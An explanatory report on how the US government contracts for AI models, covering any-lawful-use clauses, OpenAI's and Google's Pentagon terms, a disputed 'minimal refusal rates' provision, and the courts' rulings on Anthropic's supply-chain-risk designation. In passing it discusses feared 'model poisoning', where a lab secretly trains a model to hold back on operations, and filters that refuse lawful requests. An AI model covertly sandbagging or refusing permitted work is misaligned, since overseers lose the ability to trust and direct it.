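A laboratory's usage policy binds a customer only if the customer's contract incorporates it. For the US government, that depends on how it buys. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explained this in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). She was responding to a common claim in early 2026 that a company has no business restricting what the government does with its product. In her view, contractors routinely impose such restrictions, and the issue is which terms the two sides signed.

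### Which text prevails

Most federal AI purchases treat the model as ordinary commercial software. The government then buys on roughly the same terms as other customers, so the seller's usage policy applies unless the seller agrees to change it. Other ways of buying lead to different terms.

| How the government buys | Whose terms apply | Room to change them |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase | The seller's standard terms, including its usage policy | The government can ask for wider rights, but the seller can refuse or charge more |
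| AI features added to an existing software license | The terms of that license | The agency would have to reopen the whole license |
| Order from the General Services Administration's catalog | Whatever that agency agreed in the master contract | Very little for the office placing the order |
| Fully negotiated contract | Terms written for the purchase | Wide, but the process is slow and costly |
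| Prototype agreement | Whatever both sides sign | Wide, with no standard clauses to fall back on |

A usage policy term can therefore bind a civilian office that orders from the catalog but not a Pentagon command whose prototype agreement omits it. The four laboratory awards of July 2025 were prototype agreements.

If an integrator such as Palantir holds the contract with the Pentagon and a laboratory supplies Palantir, the laboratory's limits may appear only in its commercial agreement with Palantir, which the armed forces never signed. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that nobody can judge whether a laboratory's limits are enforceable without knowing which contract structure applies.

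Even a clear prohibition is hard to enforce against the government. Under a standard procurement contract, a company that believes the government has broken the terms usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Prototype agreements fall outside the law that governs those claims, so the company has only the dispute procedure it negotiated. It may also have a right to end the agreement, but doing so withdraws the model and cannot undo past uses. Tillipman doubts that this right would hold in wartime. She cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic ordered the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it running until a replacement was available.

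### The papers released in September 2026

The public saw almost nothing of the July 2025 agreements until September 2026, when The Intercept reported on documents it had obtained through its lawsuit. The documents cover the original agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, plus some later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The work ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decisions. Besides the briefings and risk forecasts discussed earlier, the companies promised to train military staff, and Google was to lead seminars on the responsible use of AI.

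The released papers give the least detail about how the work grew. Later versions of the contracts add new items for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27, 2026 amendment, which took the company's models onto classified networks, so it is unclear who oversees whom. None of the papers released for Google or xAI has such a section, but this is weak evidence that their terms differ from OpenAI's, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

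A readable part of the same amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings" that include combatant commands. OpenAI had presented its security-cleared staff as a safeguard. They may well notice misuse, but policing a command's use of the model is awkward for an engineer whose job is to make the model useful to that command.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that the documents cast doubt on the laboratories' stated limits, because the laboratories had agreed to help refine models for "autonomous systems" long before they publicly drew red lines around autonomous weapons. Her point has some force, but "autonomous systems" could include a reconnaissance drone or a driverless supply truck, and the readable text does not narrow the term.

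### The order to accept any lawful use

The Department of War's AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, changed the starting point for all such negotiations. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services, and gave him 180 days, until July 8, to do so. The order makes no exception for commercial purchases, where the seller's terms would normally apply.

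Under an any-lawful-use clause, the laboratory gives up the right to forbid lawful uses, and the government's own lawyers are the first to interpret what the law allows. LexBlog noted that the department had not yet released the new language. The clause's wording has since varied, with versions including "all lawful purposes" and "any lawful government purpose".

Tillipman reads Hegseth's order as reaching beyond contract terms. He also wanted models without usage policy constraints on lawful military work, and she thinks those constraints can reasonably include refusals and filters. On that reading, the department would not want a model that declines a lawful request because of its maker's policy.

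The Pentagon argues that if a company can make exceptions to lawful use, a private contractor chooses which lawful operations may go ahead. Hegseth said on January 12 that the department would use AI "within the laws governing the activities of the department". Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, replied in a July letter to him that a standard of all lawful use invites gross violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians (Warren (2026)). She and Hegseth disagree mainly about whether existing law adequately limits what AI makes possible.

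### What "lawful" covers: weapons

No US law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren pointed out in the same letter. The main rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department revised it in January 2023.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying what level is appropriate. An officer's decision to switch on a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles might be enough, while a strike on a vehicle in a crowded town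 would presumably need much more human judgment. Warren asked Hegseth how the department decides what is appropriate and whether it planned to change the rule.

By then President Trump had ordered Hegseth, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update the directive within 90 days of June 5, or by September 3, and to review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as a fairly obscure document that had become central to a Washington argument over whether the government has adequate guardrails for bombing with AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change how the United States approaches AI in war.

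A looser directive would widen any contract that permits all lawful uses and sets no limits of its own, without the suppliers signing anything new. Congress could also narrow these contracts by law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense authorization bill to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). If enacted, it would apply to every supplier, and the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

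### What "lawful" covers: data on Americans

Several laws restrict how the military and intelligence agencies watch Americans. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) regulates electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence, and the Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of the armed forces in domestic law enforcement. Executive Order 12333 sets rules for the intelligence agencies, and a president can rewrite it without Congress.

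These laws leave a gap for data that is for sale, as Dario Amodei argued in defending Anthropic's limits. Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly buys vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. So a promise to respect the law does not, by itself, rule out mass surveillance with AI. Trump's June memorandum has the same weakness. It forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but buying the data is generally lawful.

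Searches can also return information about Americans by accident, for example when an analyst studies a foreign network and the model returns the names of its US contacts. Warren asked whether the Pentagon's AI contracts allow this incidental surveillance.

### OpenAI's three red lines

On February 27, OpenAI signed its classified agreement, which Sam Altman later called "definitely rushed". The next day, OpenAI published part of the text alongside three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract opens with a broad permission to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The published contract wording for each red line is narrower than the red line itself, except for part of the surveillance language that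 OpenAI added in March.

**Surveillance.** The February text barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" but tied the ban to existing legal authorities, which already constrain monitoring, so it added little. It also did not specifically address purchased data. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger wording on March 2 that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought on the market.

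The March wording forbids an officer from asking the model to trace a named American through purchased location records, even if the purchase was legal. It also goes further than OpenAI's own red line by covering surveillance of a single person, not only mass surveillance. But Tillipman points out that the word "intentionally" may leave out Americans' data that turns up as a by-product of another task, and that the contract text OpenAI released does not define domestic surveillance. The new clause also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which could either reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already forbids.

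OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This could be the most effective of the March changes, because it excludes whole organizations regardless of what an analyst intended. However, the two clauses OpenAI quoted do not include it.

**Autonomous weapons.** Under the contract, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The red line has no such condition. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not prohibit the system from directing it independently. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but does not use the term "human control" for that duty, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive never triggers the clause. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that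 this reading would make the clause meaningless.

OpenAI also relies on its cloud-only arrangement, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy of the model on board. This is a good argument about drones that must keep working when an enemy jams their radios, but a weaker one about weapons with a reliable connection, which could receive instructions from a data center.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bars the system from taking over "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under law, regulation or policy. OpenAI gave social credit, in which a state scores its citizens' behavior, as an example of what its red line prevents. But if no law, regulation or policy requires a person's approval, this clause leaves the Pentagon free to automate the decision.

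### Can the agreement freeze the law?

OpenAI wrote that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so use of its models must meet today's standards even if the government later loosens the rules. If this is right, the protection is valuable, because the Pentagon can revise its own directive at any time.

The published text only partly supports the claim. Tillipman noticed that the reference to Directive 3000.09 includes a date, January 25, 2023, which suggests that the parties had a specific version in mind, though she considers this inconclusive without the rest of the contract. The date appears in the sentence requiring "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, but the sentence about human control mentions department policy without a date. A court could therefore hold the Pentagon to the 2023 testing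 rules and still let a newer policy determine when a weapon needs human control.

The years attached to the surveillance laws are even weaker evidence, because "FISA Act of 1978" is just the name of a law that Congress has amended many times. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), the two founders of the firm Virgil Law, examined the problem within days of the deal in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* They highlighted the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", which contain no date.

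Writing a legal duty into a contract still has some value. As Tillipman explains, OpenAI could not normally sue on behalf of Americans whose Fourth Amendment rights the government had violated, but it could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own agreement. OpenAI claims the right to terminate the agreement if that happens.

### When a filter blocks a lawful request

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, including the filters. The Pentagon has a right to all lawful uses. The published text does not settle whether OpenAI must remove a filter that stops a lawful request. Tillipman found it ironic that the Pentagon had objected to letting Anthropic constrain the military, then accepted an arrangement that may give OpenAI considerable control in practice.

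Altman suggested to his staff that this control depends on the government's willingness to tolerate it. He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that officials would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon tried to get a more compliant model from OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* quotes a version of the contract, numbered P00003, that lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. The document describes these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". It does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

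OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that this wording was in the signed contract. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document looked like an early draft that the department had proposed. By his account, OpenAI rejected the wording and the department agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

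The Intercept had reasons to think the document was final. Its request covered only executed contracts and asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and none of the papers it received were labeled as drafts. A separate paper, which both sides signed on February 6, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version P00003. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date.

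Whether OpenAI signed the wording is unresolved, but both sides agree on the more important point that the Pentagon wanted it, since OpenAI's own defense is that it turned the proposal down. The lawyer's reversal could be an honest correction of a filing error, which is easy to make among several versions of one contract. Bliss's statement covers only active contracts, so it would be accurate even if an earlier version had contained the phrase. The February 27 amendment has the same heading on mission models, but it does not help because the government blacked out all the text beneath it. Releasing the signed P00003 would be the simplest way to settle the matter.

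Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means few safeguards or none. That may go too far, because Claude Gov also refuses less than the public model, and a military model needs to be able to discuss air strikes. But OpenAI had advertised its agreement by contrasting it with laboratories that weakened their guardrails, so a clause promising minimal refusals would have undercut the agreement's main selling point. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles.

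### Google's agreement

Google amended its existing Pentagon contract on April 27 to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. An official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). Google has not published the text, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from the news site The Information.

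eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* relays the main wording. The parties agree that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are not intended uses of the system, and that the Pentagon "should not" use it for them "without appropriate human oversight and control". This is looser than a ban. "Should not" is normally weaker than "shall not" in a contract, and the condition about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance as long as a person supervised it. The clause does mention target selection, which OpenAI's published text does not.

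Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's claim to full discretion. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized the company for accepting "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

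| | OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance, perhaps only if human oversight is lacking |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction where existing rules require human control | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight |
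| Filters and safety settings | OpenAI claims full discretion | Google helps adjust them at the government's request |
| Source of the wording | Excerpts that OpenAI published | Press reports |

The comparison favors OpenAI, but OpenAI chose which parts of its contract to publish, while Google's terms reached the public through reporters.

Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Fortune (2026) observed that Google could defend the deal in ways it could not during the 2018 Project Maven protests. Other companies had accepted similar terms, and refusing them now carried legal and business risks. Employees who opposed the deal argued in a letter that Google could avoid harmful uses only by rejecting all classified work, because such uses could otherwise happen without their knowledge. Google had shown some restraint in February, when it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon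 contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense. The announcement, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, permits "lawful operational use" and contains no contract text. It does not explain whether "operational" narrows the permission or only describes the use.

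Fortune reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's and OpenAI's. Little else is public. Warren asked Hegseth to provide the full text of all eight agreements by July 20 and to say whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether OpenAI's contract still had the wording the company had announced in February, which nobody outside could check, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower terms than it had offered Anthropic. If it had, its insistence on any lawful use would look less like a fixed principle.

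She also asked why the Pentagon chose Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. Such a company may never have had a usage policy for the clause to override.

The Pentagon presented the agreements as a way to avoid depending on one supplier. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Both motives are plausible, and the contracts would serve either one.

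### Civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to extend the same principle to the rest of the government. In March it proposed a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have given agencies an irrevocable license for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause would have overridden the commercial terms of the seller and of any laboratory supplying the seller, reversing the normal rule for commercial purchases.

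Under the draft, a system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its supplier's discretionary policies, though the supplier would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. A laboratory could apparently have kept refusals trained into the model but not a separate filter that enforced company policy. An agency and a seller could still have changed the license terms for a particular order.

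Industry objected strongly, and GSA replaced the draft in June. The new version limits the government's license to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also exempts language models embedded in common products such as word processors. GSA accepted comments until August 3 and could adopt the clause either through formal rulemaking or as a deviation, an agency's authorized departure from the standard regulations (Parker Poe, 2026). Suppliers were much more successful in opposing the civilian draft than the Pentagon's demand, perhaps because GSA asked for public comments while the Pentagon negotiated with each company separately.

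### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

Trump's June 5 memorandum added a condition that concerns control of the technology more than its permitted uses. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The copies of Claude on classified networks already came close to meeting this condition, since Anthropic could not alter them or shut them down. OpenAI's arrangement fits less well because the company runs the filters itself and can update them. An update that blocked a type of request the day before an operation might count as preventing use. OpenAI could ask for approval before each update, but then it would no longer have full discretion over the filters.

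The memorandum also orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text does not mention usage policies, so agency heads would have to decide whether insisting on limits counts as such conduct. They can grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as testing or critical missions. This requirement also covers subcontractors, so an AI company could not avoid it by selling through an integrator.

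## What happened when Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions?

The Pentagon moved to remove Claude from its systems, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but four weeks later an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law.

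### The talks

The dispute began with a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The fullest account of what followed is Judge Lin's August 27 order in the Northern District of California, which draws on the negotiators' emails and on sworn statements.

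Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude except the two that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start and were in force when the department granted the company its security clearance and its July 2025 award. The Pentagon was therefore asking for something new, although from January 2026 it wanted the same from every supplier.

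From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side. Amodei argued, as he later did in public, that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was outdated. He added that an analyst using Claude could end up with more information about Americans than the analyst had meant to collect. He wrote in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

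Anthropic was willing to allow exceptions to the two bans, but this offer seems to have backfired. According to Michael's account of a December 4 meeting, the Pentagon would have had to call the company "in real time" to get an exception. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two restrictions. Both sides could be sincere, since a company that had banned a use outright would see allowing exceptions by phone as a concession, while a commander with minutes to act might see only a civilian executive who could say no.

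Both sides also argued in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled abuses by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". News stories quoted unnamed people close to the talks, and the two negotiators complained to each other about the "noise".

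### The Venezuela query

A question about one military operation damaged trust further. Michael said in a sworn declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, in a comment to a company that supplies operational software to the Pentagon. The court papers do not name the operation, but it is generally understood to be the January 2026 US operation in Venezuela.

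Michael complained that, while operations were under way, Anthropic had questioned a use that its own terms clearly permitted. It is unclear from the record whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability to do the task, the operation's legality or morality, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and both sides agree that Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection before the Pentagon took any action against the company.

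The incident is weak evidence that Anthropic would obstruct an operation, because a laboratory that sells through an integrator has ordinary reasons to ask how customers use its model. It better explains why the Pentagon grew uneasy, since officials could reasonably wonder whether a supplier that asked questions after one operation might object to the next.

### The ultimatum and the orders

On February 24, Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. According to Heck's sworn account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to tampering. But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

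Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry to meet defense needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

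Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period.

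A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the armed forces from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

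Other agencies acted quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on the platform it runs for other agencies, and internal State Department messages included instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

The Pentagon did the formal paperwork afterwards. Michael finished a four-page memo on the risk on March 2, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. The department's chief information officer then ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. Lin dates this order to March 5, while the appeals court dates it to March 6.

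The two sides were still negotiating. On the morning of March 4, a day after the determination, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That same day, Anthropic received Hegseth's letter announcing the designation.

### What rivals did in the same weeks

OpenAI signed its own classified agreement on February 27, the day of the deadline, with limits tied largely to existing law and policy. In an internal memo that day, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" and much of the messaging from OpenAI and the Pentagon "straight up lies". He wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept its red lines. The memo leaked in early March. Government lawyers later cited it as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but Lin noted that the press article containing it was published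 a day after the Pentagon made its determination.

Google's amended contract and the eight agreements of May followed, so Hegseth had been right that he had other vendors. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Four technology trade associations also filed in its support because their members feared that the government could treat them the same way. The only outside brief backing the Pentagon in the appeals court came from Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

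### Each side's case

The Pentagon's first argument, which also underlies its any-lawful-use clause, is that elected officials and the officers they oversee, not an unelected supplier, should choose among lawful operations. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

Its second argument is about trust in a product that nobody can fully inspect. A company that disliked an operation could train the next version of its model to hold back, and testers might not notice. Government lawyers called this "model poisoning". They eventually accepted that Anthropic could not access the copies already running on military systems, and that its technology was no riskier than any other laboratory's. Their case therefore depended on Anthropic's conduct: the Venezuela query, its insistence on the two restrictions and its press campaign during the talks. They added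 that ending the contract would not be enough, because Claude could still enter military systems through a subcontractor.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued more moderately than Hegseth had. He agreed that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objected when a supplier the armed forces depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders then cannot be sure what the product will do.

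Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes the military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It presented the restrictions as a judgment about what its product could safely do, much as an aircraft maker might refuse to approve a plane for a maneuver it had not tested. The comparison fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance, where Claude might work well and the company objects mainly on civil liberties grounds. Anthropic also said openly that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

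Anthropic's other main point was that the Pentagon could already solve the problem by buying from another company, which Anthropic was willing to help it do. Anthropic challenged the label and the wider ban, which went far beyond losing a customer.

Much depends on whether an open refusal makes a supplier more likely to interfere in secret. There is a good case that it makes interference less likely, since a company planning to tamper with its models could have signed the contract and kept its access. The government's lawyers said they would have been concerned about tampering whatever the department's contractual rights. If so, accepting the ultimatum would not have removed the risk, so it is hard to explain why Hegseth offered Anthropic that way out.

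### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes, and disputes under each go to a different court. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a supplier excluded under the 2018 law can petition the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit directly, within 60 days of the notice. Anthropic filed a case in each court on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
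|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology bought by any executive agency |
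| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

On March 26 Lin blocked Trump's government-wide order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the older law while the case continued. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. But on April 8, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the exclusion under the newer law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

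### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. Lin relied mainly on the officials' own words. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the department recording a security concern.

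Courts usually give the government more freedom when it deals with its own contractors than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this leeway did not apply because the ban on other companies' private dealings with Anthropic went beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test.

Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the older law's definition. Congress wrote that law in response to fears of hacked or counterfeit technology, and Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, rather than at openly stating a contract position. She thought that if a supplier could become an "adversary" by being stubborn and asking probing questions, the definition would place no limit on the Secretary.

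The government's explanation also changed during the case. On March 17 Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but he had still not withdrawn his order barring them.

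Hegseth had skipped required steps as well. The law requires the Secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. His six letters to congressional committees did not include that explanation. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. Lin held that the designation violated Anthropic's right to due process because the company had no chance to answer the allegations before it took effect.

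Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also repeated that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) dealt only with the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also rejected the retaliation claim. Katsas described a "deeply sobering prospect" in which an overly constrained model shuts down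 unexpectedly and a military operation fails, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The word "manipulate" matters here because a supplier that openly limits its product is not obviously sabotaging it. In everyday English, "manipulate" can mean to control or adjust something, or to do so by unfair or devious means. Under the first meaning, a laboratory that trains a model to decline certain requests is manipulating how the product works, whatever its motives. Under the second, someone would have to show that the laboratory acted in bad faith.

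The majority's result depends on something close to the first meaning. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, says the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the decision and argues that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Anthropic says the majority's rule requires no evidence of "hostility or bad motive". The broad reading has some support in the text, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary". The narrow reading also has support, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, and lawyers often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it.

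The judges' questions in May had pointed the same way. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Katsas said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Both remarks would apply to any laboratory's model, so they do not by themselves explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic's.

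Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing she had asked for evidence of bad intent. "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," she said, as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), and she called the decision "a spectacular overreach". She had nevertheless sat on the panel that refused in April to pause the exclusion, so her view of the law did not mean she thought a court should step in at once.

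### Why the courts differed

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. A company could fall outside the older definition, which uses the word "adversary", and still meet the newer one. The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which made it easier to see punishment as the purpose. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, a much more ordinary decision for a buyer.

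The courts also differed in how much they deferred to the government. Lin asked whether the government could point to any concrete reason to expect sabotage. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* noted that Trump had appointed Katsas and Rao, while President Biden had appointed Lin. Party doesn't fully explain the difference, since Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

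The rulings conflict most directly on motive. Hegseth took both actions on the same day, in response to the same dispute. Lin concluded that he would not have acted as he did without Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought the refusal itself was a reasonable ground. Both could be partly right if Hegseth would have removed Claude anyway but added the wider penalties because he was angry.

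Notice was also in dispute. The 2018 law normally gives a supplier a chance to respond first, but an agency head can delay this when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The majority accepted the Pentagon's use of this exception. Yet the department gave itself 180 days to remove the product. A gradual withdrawal was sensible during a war, but it weakens the claim that there was no time to hear from the company.

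### The appeal

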